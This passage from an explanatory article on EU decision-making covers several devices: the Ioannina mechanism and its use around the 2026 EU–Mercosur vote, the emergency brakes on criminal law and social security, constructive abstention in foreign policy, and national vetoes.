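| 1995 to 2004 | 26 of 87 votes | 23 votes | A text with at least 65 votes |
| November 2014 to March 2017 | 13 states, or at least four with more than 35% of the population | 10 states, or 26.25% of the population | A satisfactory solution |
| Since April 2017 | The same | 8 states, or 19.25% of the population | A satisfactory solution |

The House of Lords Select Committee on European Union's *The UK's Position Under the New QMV Rules* rounds the population trigger up to 19.3%, and Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster* rounds it down to 19.2%. Taylor makes a more serious mistake when he gives the trigger as 55% of the EU's population or of its member states. A footnote in the Council of the European Union's *New method of calculating a qualified majority in the Council* (2014) can be misread the same way. Four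 or more opposing states with 55% of the population would not need the mechanism, because they could block the decision outright.

The 2007 Decision refers only to the part of the treaty article that sets the 55% and 65% thresholds for a majority. The requirement that a blocking minority include at least four states comes in the next part, so it does not seem to apply here. The House of Lords paper calculated on this basis that after April 2017 the UK could trigger the mechanism with Germany, France, Italy, Spain or Poland as its only ally. On the population figures for 2026, France (15.18%) and Romania (4.21%) could do so together. Germany, France and Italy together cannot block a law, but they could insist on more discussion. Small states can use the other route, which depends on the number of states rather than their population. In the Council's population table for 2014, the eight smallest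 members together had less than 3% of the EU's people.

The mechanism still leaves some minorities unprotected. In December 2025, six states voted against the Annual Solidarity Pool or abstained. Together they had about 17% of the EU's population, so they would have missed both triggers even if abstentions counted as opposition.

Once opponents reach a trigger, the minister who chairs the Council must take "any initiative necessary" to widen the agreement, with the Commission's help, and the other ministers must assist. This could mean redrafting an article, adding an exemption or putting off the vote until the next meeting. The opponents do not have to show that the matter is vital to them. However, unlike the 1994 version, the present text sets no target number of votes for the talks, so the chair can argue that the Council has tried hard enough even if nobody has changed sides.

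The talks must also respect any time limit in EU law. The treaties give the Council three months to decide at the second reading of a law, but set no limit at the first reading, when most laws pass. Taylor's inference that opponents could never gain more than about three months, because the Council generally has that long to decide, is therefore too sweeping. At first reading, the only limit on the delay is that it must be "reasonable", and the presidency and the majority are the first to judge what that means. A state that thought the vote had come too soon could presumably ask the Court of Justice to annul the act, which it could not have done by relying on the Luxembourg compromise alone.

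Poland also secured protection against repeal. The European Union's *Protocol (No 9) on the Decision of the Council* (2016) requires the European Council to discuss any draft that would amend or abolish the Decision, acting by consensus, before ministers may examine it. The same applies to drafts that would indirectly change the Decision's scope or meaning through another law. The protocol has the same rank as the treaties. A single national leader can therefore stop the majority from removing the mechanism, although the mechanism itself does not let a single leader stop a law. The UK later negotiated a similar device for states outside the euro in its 2016 settlement, which never took effect.

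### The EU–Mercosur vote of January 2026

The states that lost the Mercosur vote on 9 January 2026 easily met the conditions for using the mechanism. Notes from Poland (2026) reported that France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland had about 29% of the EU's population, or roughly 130 million people. The trigger was 87 million. They would also have met the stricter trigger that applied until 2017. France and Poland could have invoked the mechanism without the other three.

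The Council finished the vote within a day. The member states' ambassadors met that Friday and agreed on a written procedure, in which governments vote by email. The Council of the European Union's *Umowy UE–Mercosur* (2026), the notice that opened the procedure, gave governments until 17.00 the same day to vote yes, vote no or abstain. The notice misprints the month as December. The Cypriot presidency announced the result before 18.00, according to European Newsroom.

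There is no public record that any of the five asked for the Ioannina mechanism. The file of the written procedure contains statements by only two governments, France and Hungary, according to the Council of the European Union's *Public access to documents* (2026). The Council released Hungary's statement but withheld France's on the ground that releasing it could harm relations with the Mercosur countries. It said the French statement explained why France had not supported the signature. That statement could still include a request for more talks, or one of the governments could have made the request orally among the ambassadors. Neither is likely, because farmers were protesting in both France and Poland, which gave their governments a strong reason to publicise such a request.

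An invocation would have obliged the presidency to seek wider agreement, and no legal deadline required the EU to sign in January. But the majority could have replied that the Council had already done what the mechanism demands. France had lobbied for a postponement in December, when Italy was also against the agreement. With Italy, the opponents had about 42% of the population, and the leaders put off the signature until January. The Commission used the time to offer concessions:

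- It promised stronger controls on pesticide residues, a crisis fund for farmers and lower duties on fertiliser, according to The Financial Express' *EU envoys provisionally approve signing of record Mercosur trade deal*.
- Just before the main vote, the member states approved a clause under which a fall of 5% in the price of sensitive products would trigger protective measures. The earlier proposal had set the figure at 8%.

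The opponents had won time and concessions by threatening to block the agreement, but they could no longer make that threat after Italy changed sides.

They turned to other institutions. The French agriculture minister, Annie Genevard, promised to fight the agreement in the European Parliament. On 21 January the Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with the treaties (Polskie Radio, 2026). *Delay of EU-Mercosur deal sparks discontent in Berlin* (Kozaczyńska, 2026) reported that the vote halted ratification and that the Court might need up to two years. A majority of ten in the Parliament could thus delay ratification for as long as Kaczyński had wanted in 2007. The EU still began applying the trade rules provisionally on 1 May.

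On the day of the vote, Poland's government promised to bring a court case, while the Polish president's spokesman accused it of making no real effort to build a blocking coalition, according to PAP's *Most EU countries back Mercosur trade deal, Poland votes against*. On 10 May Poland itself asked the Court to annul the Council's decision and to suspend the agreement in the meantime. Euronews' *Poland takes Mercosur fight to EU court* (2026) reported that, according to the Polish agriculture minister, no other member state had sued.

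The Court's vice-president refused the suspension on 29 September. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026), Poland argued that the Council had infringed the treaties, abused its powers and breached its duty of sincere cooperation. The press release does not mention Ioannina among these arguments. The vice-president held that Poland had not shown serious and irreparable damage was likely before the final judgment. Poland had given no specific evidence that EU farms would have to close, and the agreement allows the EU to stop unsafe imports. He did not rule on whether the Council's decision was lawful, and the main case continues.

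Poland and the other opponents can still veto only the full partnership agreement, which every member state must ratify. The Commission had split the deal into this agreement and an interim one, which contains only the trade provisions and needs no national ratification. PISM's *The EU and Mercosur Sign Partnership Agreement* (2026) explains that the Commission did this to reduce the risk of rejection. If one state refuses to ratify the full agreement, it will not enter into force, but the interim agreement can stay in place much longer than planned.

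## How do the emergency brakes on criminal law and social security work?

A government can pull an emergency brake alone, whereas it needs allies to use the Ioannina mechanism or the Luxembourg veto. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains three emergency brakes that apply to ordinary EU laws. Article 82(3) covers criminal procedure, Article 83(3) covers the definition of crimes and their penalties, and Article 48 covers social security for people who move between member states to work. The Council normally decides by qualified majority in these fields, so without the brake, a state with too few allies to block a draft would lose the vote.

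### Which drafts a state can stop

Under Article 82, the EU can set minimum rules on the use of evidence from other member states, the rights of suspects and defendants, and the rights of victims. Ministers can add other aspects of criminal procedure to this list, but only unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent. Because the rules are minimums, a state may always protect individuals better. A country whose police already let suspects call a lawyer at once has little reason to object to a directive that sets a limit of six hours. The brake matters mainly to states that give less protection, or that would have to change how they organise criminal investigations.

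Article 83 covers what counts as a crime and how severely courts can punish it. It applies to serious cross-border crime such as terrorism, human trafficking, money laundering and computer crime. *A Union of Criminal Law* (Stewart, 2024) gives the example of a 2017 directive on terrorism, which defines public provocation to commit a terrorist offence, online or offline. A state with strong constitutional protection for speech might object to such a definition. The EU can also require criminal penalties to enforce common rules it already has. The Council adopts these directives by the same procedure it used for the rules themselves, so if the rules required unanimity, every state can also veto the penalties and does not need a brake.

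The criminal law brakes do not apply to rules made under Article 82(1), which oblige courts and police in one state to carry out decisions from another, such as an order to hand over a suspect. No single state can suspend a draft of these rules, even though they can affect a national system as deeply as a common minimum standard.

Article 48 concerns workers and self-employed people who move within the EU, along with their dependants. Suppose someone pays pension contributions for nine years in one country and six in another. If each country requires fifteen years, neither would pay her a pension under its own rules. EU law obliges each to count the years she contributed in the other, so she qualifies. It also obliges states to pay benefits to people who live elsewhere in the EU. Changes to these rules can shift large costs from one national budget to another.

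### From suspension to outcome

All three brakes begin as in the six-hour limit example. A minister asks for the draft to be referred to the national leaders, the legislative procedure stops, and the leaders have four months to discuss the draft. The treaty calls the minister's step a request, but no other government has to approve it. The leaders normally meet at least four times a year, so they usually wouldn't need a special summit.

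The articles differ in the harm a state must claim and in what happens if the leaders disagree.

| | Criminal law: Articles 82(3) and 83(3) | Social security: Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must claim | The draft would affect "fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system" | The draft would affect "important aspects of its social security system", such as its coverage, cost or funding, or would upset the system's finances |
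| The leaders agree to continue | The draft returns to the Council and the procedure resumes | The same |
| The leaders disagree, and at least nine states want the law | Those states may adopt it among themselves | The draft fails |
| The leaders disagree, and fewer than nine states want the law | The draft stays blocked | The draft fails |
| The leaders ask the Commission for a new proposal | The treaty does not mention this outcome | The original draft fails |

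Under the criminal law articles, the leaders can send a draft back only by consensus. The head of the government that pulled the brake takes part in that decision, so the others cannot release the brake without its agreement. They can offer it changes to the text, an exemption or something it wants in another negotiation. If it accepts, the draft returns to the Council, where the usual voting rules apply again and its partners could still outvote it on the final text. The treaty does not specify whether the government could pull the brake a second time.

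States that want to proceed through enhanced cooperation after a disagreement must notify the Parliament, the Council and the Commission within the same four months. Under the treaty, the necessary authorisation is then treated as already granted. According to Stewart, enhanced cooperation is the only way to make the draft applicable once the leaders have failed to agree. A state that pulls the criminal law brake can therefore avoid being bound by the directive, but it cannot stop a large enough group of other states from adopting the same rules.

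Under Article 48, by contrast, a proposal fails if the European Council can't agree. Suppose the Commission proposed that cross-border commuters who lose their jobs should receive unemployment benefit for a year from the country where they last worked, instead of the country where they live. A small state with many foreign commuters might face a much larger bill. It could declare that the draft would affect the cost of its social security system, then refuse to agree to anything in the European Council. After four months without action, the proposal would be deemed "not to have been adopted". The existing rules would remain in force, even if the other 26 states wanted the change.

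Article 48 gives other states no automatic right to go ahead without the objecting state. This may be because a rule for adding up a worker's insurance periods is useful only if both countries where she worked apply it, whereas nine states could punish the same crimes without help from the rest. Article 48 is much closer to an ordinary veto than the criminal law brakes are. The objecting state still has to refer the matter to national leaders and claim a specific kind of harm, but it can then defeat the proposal by withholding its agreement.

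It is also easier for a state to claim grounds for using the social security brake. The state only has to say that a proposal would affect an "important" aspect of its system, and the treaty lists cost as one. Most changes to benefits for mobile workers cost some government money, so at least one state could probably make a plausible claim against almost any significant reform.

### Why governments wrote the brakes

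The European Communities had no power to make criminal law at first. Stewart traces the change to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which made justice a subject of EU cooperation, and the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, which introduced framework decisions. These obliged states to achieve a common objective but left them some choice about how. The Council had to adopt them unanimously, so each government could insist on wording that suited its own law.

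This made it difficult to agree on anything substantial. *Police and criminal law in the Treaty of Lisbon* describes texts that negotiators drafted so carefully that hardly any state had to change its legislation. Council officials sarcastically called the result "virtual law". Its examples include measures on criminal organisations and on corruption in private companies. The enlargements of 2004 and 2007 made the problem worse by adding twelve governments that had to agree.

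A draft framework decision on criminal proceedings failed in this way in 2007. According to Parltrack, at least 21 states thought the EU could make rules for purely domestic cases, while the others wanted rules only for cross-border cases. The ministers could not reach a consensus in June, and the draft never became law. Under majority voting, those 21 states would probably have outvoted the others.

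Unanimity did not always have this effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ministers met within days and called for faster work on justice. In June 2002 the Council adopted the European arrest warrant, under which states surrender suspects and convicts to each other. But governments could not expect a crisis of that size to speed up every criminal law.

The convention of politicians that drafted the Constitutional Treaty in 2002 and 2003 had a working group on justice, Working Group X. Öberg (2021), in *Exit, voice and consensus*, recounts that the group argued strongly for majority voting on criminal law. Several governments that had not helped draft the relevant provisions considered this premature. When the member states negotiated the final text, these governments proposed the emergency brake, which appears in papers for a 2003 meeting in Naples. They accepted majority voting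 in return for a way to stop laws that would damage their own criminal justice systems. The Constitutional Treaty never came into force, but the Lisbon Treaty kept both majority voting and the brakes.

Öberg explains this bargain with two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Governments that gave up unanimity could no longer easily keep out of a criminal law they opposed, and the brake gave them a stronger voice in return. This describes the suspension well, since it forces the other leaders to listen. The final stage is closer to exit, because a state that holds out while nine others proceed has in effect left that law.

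In the Lisbon Treaty, governments also moved social security for mobile workers from unanimity to majority voting and gave it a brake. An EU glossary links the brake clauses in general to the extension of majority voting. The reason for the stricter outcome under Article 48, the social security brake, is less well documented than the dispute over criminal law.

### What counts as "fundamental", and who decides?

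The treaty does not define the fundamental aspects of a criminal justice system. Rosin and Kärner (2018), in *The Limitations of the Harmonisation of Criminal Law in the European Union*, describe an effect on such an aspect as a prerequisite for using the brake. But the treaty requires only that a member of the Council "considers" that the draft would have this effect. A state that honestly misjudged the draft could therefore still have acted lawfully.

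Öberg suggests two ways a national rule could qualify. First, it may qualify because of its place in the legal system, if it is a central principle of criminal justice and has firm support in legislation, court decisions or the documents that explain a law's purpose. His examples are proportionate sentencing and judges' freedom to assess evidence for themselves. Second, a rule may qualify because of legal tradition, if the draft would disturb a long-established way of thinking about criminal justice, even if no constitution protects it.

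Öberg illustrates the first with the *Melloni* case. Italy had asked Spain to hand over a man it had convicted in his absence. Spain's constitution, as its Constitutional Court interpreted it, gave such a person the right to challenge the conviction. The Court of Justice held that Spanish judges could not apply this standard, because that would undermine the primacy and effectiveness of EU law. Öberg argues that the Spanish rule was nonetheless a fundamental aspect of Spain's system, since it came from the constitution and allowed no exceptions.

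The case shows why a government might want to act before a law passes. Once it has passed, even a constitutional principle may not free the country's courts from applying it. However, the brake would probably not have helped Spain. The dispute concerned surrendering a convict to another country, and a new law on that subject would most likely fall under Article 82(1), which has no brake.

Öberg uses access to a lawyer as his example of a conflict with tradition. In inquisitorial systems, a judge or prosecutor directs the investigation and collects evidence for and against the suspect, whereas in adversarial systems the prosecution and the defence each build their own case. A lawyer who intervenes actively from the first police interview fits the adversarial model better, and states with inquisitorial traditions strongly resisted giving lawyers this role during negotiations on an EU directive.

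The test based on tradition is rather broad, because most rules on interrogation, evidence or sentencing have a long national history and a competent ministry could usually present them as part of a legal culture. Under Öberg's tests, a state probably could not use the brake if it objected only to the expense of having more lawyers on call at night, whereas a comparable complaint about the cost of benefits would be enough under Article 48.

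When a state pulls an emergency brake, the procedure stops whether or not other governments believe its claim, because they have no formal power to reject it. They can respond only in the European Council, by arguing with the state or by preparing to go ahead without it. When the UK invoked the Luxembourg compromise in 1982, by contrast, other governments could reject its claim because the UK needed their votes.

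The Court of Justice could in principle review the claim. Öberg explains that the Commission or another member state would have to bring a case against the state that had pulled the brake, arguing that it had broken Article 83(3) and its duty of sincere cooperation with the other members. He thinks the Court could define which kinds of national rule may count as fundamental, but could not decide which of a country's rules matter most to it, because the Court's task is to interpret EU law. In his view, the Court should intervene only in cases of manifest abuse, when someone has proved that a government acted mainly for political reasons.

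This standard would cover a government that stopped a directive on victims' rights to obtain a budget rebate, much as the UK tried to do with farm prices. But the government would almost certainly give a respectable legal reason as well, which would make the standard difficult to apply. The Court would also struggle to act in time, because the case would very likely take longer than four months, and by then the leaders would have reached an agreement or nine states would have decided to proceed. Öberg is right that the brake is legally weaker than a veto, which a state can use without giving any reason, but the possibility of a court case would probably deter only a government with no plausible argument.

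### Who can pull the brake in Germany?

The treaty lets "a member of the Council", meaning a government minister, pull a brake. National law determines whether the minister can decide alone. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered this when it reviewed the Lisbon Treaty. Its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) gave a special responsibility for European integration to both the Bundestag, the chamber of parliament that citizens elect, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the governments of the federal states.

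The judges also objected to a law meant to accompany the treaty, because it gave parliament too little influence. The parties in the Bundestag prepared a replacement that August. Their bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Ausweitung und Stärkung der Rechte des Bundestages*, summarises what the court required for the emergency brakes. The German minister could use them only if the Bundestag gave the instruction and, where the subject also concerned the federal states, the Bundesrat did too.

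Halberstam and Mollers (2009) criticised this as a "forced legislative vote". Read literally, the judgment would prevent a minister from stopping a harmful draft until parliament had debated it and voted. This could make the brake less useful to Germany in a fast negotiation.

The *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz* (2009), or Responsibility for Integration Act, which parliament passed in September 2009, requires the minister to pull the brake if the Bundestag says so. The Bundesrat can give the same order when a draft mainly concerns subjects in which the federal states have a strong role, such as those on which federal laws need its consent. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's explanation of the bill, the government may also pull the brake without any instruction. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's own summary of the judgment, which said the government could do so "only" on instruction.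 In practice, the Act allows either the government or parliament to stop a draft, whereas the court seemed to want them to act together.

The Bundestag is fairly unlikely to give the government an instruction it doesn't want, because the same parties usually control both. The Bundesrat often has a different majority, so its power may matter more, although it covers fewer subjects.

Parliament also needs to know about a problematic draft early enough to act. The Act requires the government to send both chambers a detailed assessment within two weeks of receiving a proposal. If the brake might be appropriate, the government must explain whether the draft would affect fundamental aspects of German criminal law or important aspects of German social security. When another member state uses a brake, the government must inform parliament in writing without delay and pass on that state's reasons.

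Members of the Green party, which had co-sponsored the bill, noticed a gap in it. An instruction would bind the minister in the Council, but pulling the brake would move the matter to the European Council, where the chancellor represents Germany. In their amendment *Änderungsantrag*, Steenblock, Dückert and colleagues (2009) warned that she could agree to the draft there and so release the brake that parliament had ordered. They proposed that the instruction should bind her too, unless the chamber that gave it changed its mind, and that it should also stop Germany from joining other states in adopting the same draft through enhanced cooperation.

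The Act does not contain their proposed paragraph. The Bundestag's explanation notes only that parliament can influence the government during the leaders' talks by issuing opinions under the constitution. German law therefore gives parliament firm control over starting the suspension but much less over ending it. A chancellor who disagreed with the instruction could carry it out and then accept a modest concession in the European Council.

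### Has any state pulled a brake?

Öberg examined the directives adopted under Articles 82(2) and 83 after the Lisbon Treaty came into force and found that no state had used either criminal law brake by October 2021. His review does not cover the following five years. A later use would have been hard to keep secret, because it would have gone to 27 national leaders and the German government would have had to report it to parliament. Both brakes therefore probably remain unused in 2026, though this has not been established.

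Only five directives in his review attracted any votes against or abstentions:

- attacks on information systems (2013)
- access to a lawyer (2013)
- legal aid (2016)
- fraud against the EU's financial interests (2017)
- money laundering (2018)

Öberg does not report any government formally threatening to pull a brake. Belgium and Poland came closest, because they objected on much the same grounds that the treaty gives for pulling one.

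Many states strongly opposed the Commission's proposal on access to a lawyer because they thought the right was too broad. Belgium argued in 2012 that it would infringe central principles of Belgian criminal justice, in particular the largely inquisitorial nature of the preliminary investigation. Öberg thinks this objection was enough to justify pulling the brake. The negotiators weakened the proposal in several respects but kept the basic right to a lawyer, so Belgium's main objection remained. Belgium abstained in the final vote, but the proposal had enough support to pass without it.

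Poland made a similar statement about the directive on legal aid, the public funding of lawyers for people who cannot pay. It criticised the directive's wide scope and pointed out that states disagreed about how to balance suspects' rights against the need to fight crime effectively. Öberg calls this an "emergency-brake" type of statement. The final text was narrower than the Commission's proposal but kept the core principles. Poland abstained in the vote.

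It is harder to establish whether governments softened a draft because they feared that a state would use the brake. The best candidate is the directive on fraud against the EU's financial interests. Several states claimed that including value added tax (VAT) would harm their criminal justice systems, and the final version covers only serious cross-border VAT fraud. Öberg considers this a substantial concession. But the supporters also needed a qualified majority, so they may have made it to avoid a blocking minority rather than a brake.

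The evidence is even weaker for the 2016 directive on the presumption of innocence. Ministers disagreed most about trials in the defendant's absence, and the final rule was less ambitious than the Commission's proposal. Öberg accepts that fear of a deadlock may have contributed to this, but because the basic design changed little, he concludes that the possibility of a brake had no direct influence on the outcome.

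The directive on access to a lawyer is more informative because Belgium objected on principle and was too small to block the text by itself. If the brake's existence alone gave a single state great influence, Belgium should have obtained more than it did. This is only one case, and Öberg's evidence comes from laws that passed, so it would not include proposals that the Commission abandoned or never made because it expected a state to use the brake. Before the Lisbon Treaty, British parliamentary committees predicted that the brake would discourage majority decisions or seriously hamper EU action on criminal law. The steady adoption of directives since then counts against the stronger prediction.

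Öberg infers that governments would rather join a blocking minority than take the political risk of using the brake alone. Some governments have also disputed which treaty article a draft should be based on, because a different article may require unanimity. A government that wins this argument gets a full veto without having to claim that the draft would damage its criminal justice system.

No comparable review exists for the social security brake, and no state is known to have used it or threatened to. A dispute in 2019 shows how states can defeat a social security law without it. The Council and the Parliament had provisionally agreed to change the rules for mobile workers. Agence Europe's *No qualified majority among Member States to support provisional agreement* reported that the ambassadors of only 17 states supported the deal on 29 March. The EU then had 28 members, so 17 met the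 55% condition, and the supporters must have fallen short of 65% of the population. The other states could therefore stop the deal without referring it to the European Council.

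## How can one state stand aside from or stop a foreign policy decision?

In foreign policy a government rarely needs an emergency brake, because its vote against a proposal is usually enough to defeat it. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union makes unanimity the general rule for the common foreign and security policy (CFSP), which includes sanctions, missions abroad and joint statements. Under the same article, a state can use constructive abstention to stay out of a decision without stopping it. In the few matters that the Council decides by qualified majority, it can also prevent the vote by citing vital reasons of national policy.

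| What the state does | What happens to the decision | What the state must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against, where unanimity applies | It fails | Nothing |
| Abstains, where unanimity applies | It can pass | Apply it |
| Abstains and makes a formal declaration | It can pass, unless too many states do the same | Refrain from impeding it |
| Opposes a majority vote for vital reasons | No vote takes place | Discuss a solution with the High Representative |

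### What an abstaining state still owes

A state that simply abstains must still apply the decision. Bartoloni (2023), in *Simple Abstention and Constructive Abstention in the Context of International Economic Sanctions*, describes the effect of such an abstention as purely political, since it only expresses the government's dissent.

A state that abstains constructively need not give reasons for its formal declaration, and the other states must respect its position. It need not apply the decision, but it must not impede the EU's action. Suppose the EU decides to send police trainers to a neighbouring country and one member formally abstains. That member could keep its own police at home, but could not sign an agreement with that country to keep the EU's trainers out.

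Such declarations block a decision if they come from at least a third of the states with at least a third of the EU's population, which now means nine states with about 150.7 million people. Ordinary abstentions do not count towards either third. On the Council's figures for 2026, Germany and France together have 33.65% of the population, so they could block a decision with any seven other states. The 13 smallest states have too few people to block one by themselves.

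Formal abstentions defeat a decision only if they come from at least a third of the states and those states hold at least a third of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy could therefore all formally abstain without defeating it. Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, gets this slightly wrong. He infers that a decision needs the approval of two thirds of the states, representing two thirds of the population. He is right that the clause lets the EU act without everyone's approval, but this works only if every government that disagrees is willing to abstain.

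### Which states have used it

Cyprus, which opposed Kosovo's independence from Serbia, made the first known use of the clause in February 2008. It formally abstained when the EU set up EULEX Kosovo, a mission to support the rule of law there.

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Austria, Ireland and Malta formally abstained on the EU's decision to supply lethal weapons to the Ukrainian army. The money came from the European Peace Facility, a fund for military aid that member states finance directly. According to a report quoted by Bartoloni, the three countries abstained because of apparent legal barriers in their constitutions. Under the fund's rules, a state that formally abstains on lethal equipment does not have to pay for it. The three governments could therefore stay out of arming Ukraine without preventing other member states from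 doing so.

In the Euronews article *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, Kiorri counts only these two uses. But Hungary also formally abstained on 17 October 2022, when the Council created a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. Its foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said Hungary would not send trainers or contribute to the costs, according to *Only EU Country Not to Support Training Mission for Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2022). The Martens Centre's *With the new Ukraine Mission, EU Military Training Becomes More Geopolitical* confirms that Hungary used the treaty clause.

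Szijjártó later announced that Hungary would use constructive abstention on two plans to supply Ukraine with ammunition, each worth €1 billion. He explained in the Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Hungary will not participate in the arms transfers to Ukraine* that Hungary's share of the first plan, roughly €10 million, would instead pay for stability in the Western Balkans and efforts to reduce migration. A press release by the Court of Justice of the EU (2026) also mentions a formal abstention, in a dispute over Peace Facility money that came from frozen Russian assets. States have used constructive abstention for at least three decisions, and probably for a few more.

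Hungary's best-known act of standing aside came in December 2023, when Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room and the other 26 national leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. The decision required unanimity, and Orbán opposed it. His political director said that Hungary had not blocked the decision but took no responsibility for it, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary Skips Vote on Ukraine's EU Accession*. This was not a constructive abstention, because Hungary made no formal declaration and the admission of new members is not part of the CFSP. Leaving the room gave Hungary no exemption, but it could still veto later steps in the talks. FIIA, a Finnish research institute, cites the episode as one in which strong pressure from key governments persuaded Hungary to withdraw a veto.

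### Why abstention does not work well for sanctions

Every confirmed use of constructive abstention concerns a mission or military aid. A state can stay out of these by withholding its money and staff, and the others can usually manage without its contribution. Staying out of economic sanctions is much harder, for reasons Bartoloni explains.

Economic sanctions normally require two legal acts. Ministers first adopt a CFSP decision unanimously. They then adopt a regulation by qualified majority, which companies and authorities across the EU must obey. A state that formally abstained on a decision to ban imports of Russian steel would not have to apply that decision, but the regulation would still require it to enforce the ban, even if it had voted against the regulation.

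Bartoloni proposes extending the abstention to the regulation. She relies on the Court of Justice's *Bank Refah* judgment, which treated the two acts as parts of a coherent system and allowed people harmed by either to claim damages. But she acknowledges that Russian steel could then enter the EU through the abstaining state and move freely to the other 26. To avoid impeding the sanctions, the abstaining state would have to stop this trade, and would end up enforcing much of the ban it had tried to avoid. She therefore thinks that constructive abstention from sanctions decisions offers a state little more than ordinary abstention does.

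A state that needs protection from a sanction is better off threatening a veto than abstaining, and governments seem to recognise this. In October 2022, Belgium abstained on the EU's eighth package of sanctions against Russia because it feared for its steel industry. Prime Minister Alexander De Croo said that Belgium chose not to oppose the package because it did not want to break European solidarity. This was an ordinary abstention, so the sanctions applied to Belgium in full. Hungary gained more from the sixth package by refusing to agree to a complete ban on Russian oil. After long negotiations, the ban temporarily exempted oil arriving by pipeline, on which Hungary depended.

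### The brake on majority decisions

The Council can adopt a foreign policy decision by qualified majority in four cases:

- It defines an EU action or position on the basis of a European Council decision about the EU's strategic interests and objectives.
- The High Representative proposes an action or position after a specific request from the European Council.
- It implements an action or position that it has already adopted.
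- It appoints a special representative, an envoy for a particular region or subject.

In the first two cases, the leaders of all the member states must reach an agreement before ministers can vote by majority. In the third, the Council has usually adopted the original decision unanimously. Majority voting therefore mainly settles the details of a policy that every government has already accepted or at least allowed. Decisions with military or defence implications always require unanimity.

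A state that expects to lose one of these votes can use the emergency brake. Suppose the leaders ask the High Representative to propose sanctions against officials who rigged an election in a neighbouring country, and she proposes to ban 40 of them from entering the EU. One of the 40 runs the company that supplies a member state with most of its gas. That state's minister can declare that it intends to oppose the ban "for vital and stated reasons of national policy". What follows depends on the High Representative and the other ministers:

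1. The ministers may not vote.
2. The High Representative consults the government closely and looks for a solution it can accept. She might remove the company's director from the list, or give the state time to find another supplier.
3. If she fails, the ministers may decide by qualified majority to refer the matter to the European Council. They don't have to, and can simply leave the proposal blocked.
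4. If they refer it, the leaders decide unanimously, so the objecting state can veto the ban.

The state is in a stronger position here than when it uses the criminal law brake. Article 31 sets no time limit on the High Representative's search and does not give nine other states an automatic right to go ahead. A referral would put the state's leader under pressure from 26 colleagues, but they could not outvote that leader.

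The brake requires "stated" reasons, unlike an ordinary veto in the Council, but nobody has the power to decide whether those reasons are vital. Öberg thinks the Court of Justice could act against an obvious abuse of the criminal law brake. The Court is much less likely to do so in foreign policy, where its jurisdiction is limited.

There is no known case of a government using this brake. Ministers discuss foreign policy in private, so a brief threat to use it might never have become public. States have also had few occasions to need it. Duval reports that most governments have resisted making majority voting the norm in foreign policy, because they fear losing their veto later. They also worry that the European Council would be gridlocked if ministers kept referring the details of individual measures to it. Szép and Wessel, in *Mapping the Current Legal Basis and Governance Structures of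 the EU’s CFSP*, call the treaty's rarely used options for more flexible decisions "sleeping beauties".

### How often states cast a veto

By contrast, states veto decisions fairly often. Ovádek's *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* is a public list of vetoes since June 2011. It defines a veto as a case in which a state temporarily or permanently blocks common EU action by opposing a measure that requires every member's agreement. Heinz (2026) reported a count of 48 in March 2026, including 21 by Hungary. Euronews' *Is the EU's own veto right a leverage tool?* (2026) lists Poland second with seven, followed by Slovakia, the Netherlands, Austria and Greece.

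These figures cover every field in which the EU decides unanimously, including tax and the admission of new members, not only foreign policy. If two states block the same measure, Ovádek records two vetoes, as he did when Hungary and Slovakia stopped sanctions against Georgian officials in December 2024. He also counts repeated vetoes on the same issue. A Czech veto on a statement calling for a ceasefire in Lebanon counts the same as a veto on a minimum corporate tax, though he notes that the tax matters much more.

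The 21 Hungarian vetoes on Ovádek's list include one on a statement about the Belarusian election of January 2025. Euronews (2026) therefore misread the data when it described all 21 as blocking aid to Ukraine or sanctions against Russia.

The true number of vetoes is probably higher. Ovádek relies on press reports, which miss some disputes. If a state has blocked something for years, the Council may stop putting it on the agenda, as happened with membership talks for Macedonia, which Greece obstructed for more than a decade over the country's name. A second opponent may also stay silent because it knows another state will cast the veto. Ovádek (2025) adds that a state can gain a good deal by threatening a veto it never casts. The other governments may change the proposal to suit that state, or release EU money they had withheld over its breaches of the rule of law.

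Vetoes have become more common, at least in the press reports. Half of Hungary's first 18 came after October 2023. The Lisbon Treaty may explain some of the longer-term increase, because it created the present post of High Representative, who proposes many joint statements that governments can veto.

### Would majority voting with a safety net change much?

Under Article 31(3), one of the passerelle clauses, the European Council can unanimously extend majority voting to other foreign policy decisions, except on military or defence matters. Kiorri reports that EU leaders have not used any of these clauses since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009.

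Germany and several partners have tried to persuade the reluctant governments by promising them continued protection. In May 2023 they founded a "Group of Friends" to promote the majority voting that the treaties already allow. By July 2025 it had 12 members, according to the Council of the EU's *AOB for the meeting of the Foreign Affairs Council* (2025). All but France, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had sent the EU's diplomatic service a paper on ways to use majority voting, "including the safety net", while protecting every state's vital national interests. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Taming national interests within the CFSP* describes the proposed "sovereignty safety net" as "enhanced veto options" for matters that affect national interests.

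The safety net is therefore a kind of emergency brake. A state would normally have to accept being outvoted, but it could still stop a decision that it considered a threat to its vital interests. This might discourage vetoes on minor questions, such as the wording of a statement, because a government would have to claim publicly that its vital interests were at stake. It would do much less to prevent a determined government from blocking a decision, unless someone else could judge the claim.

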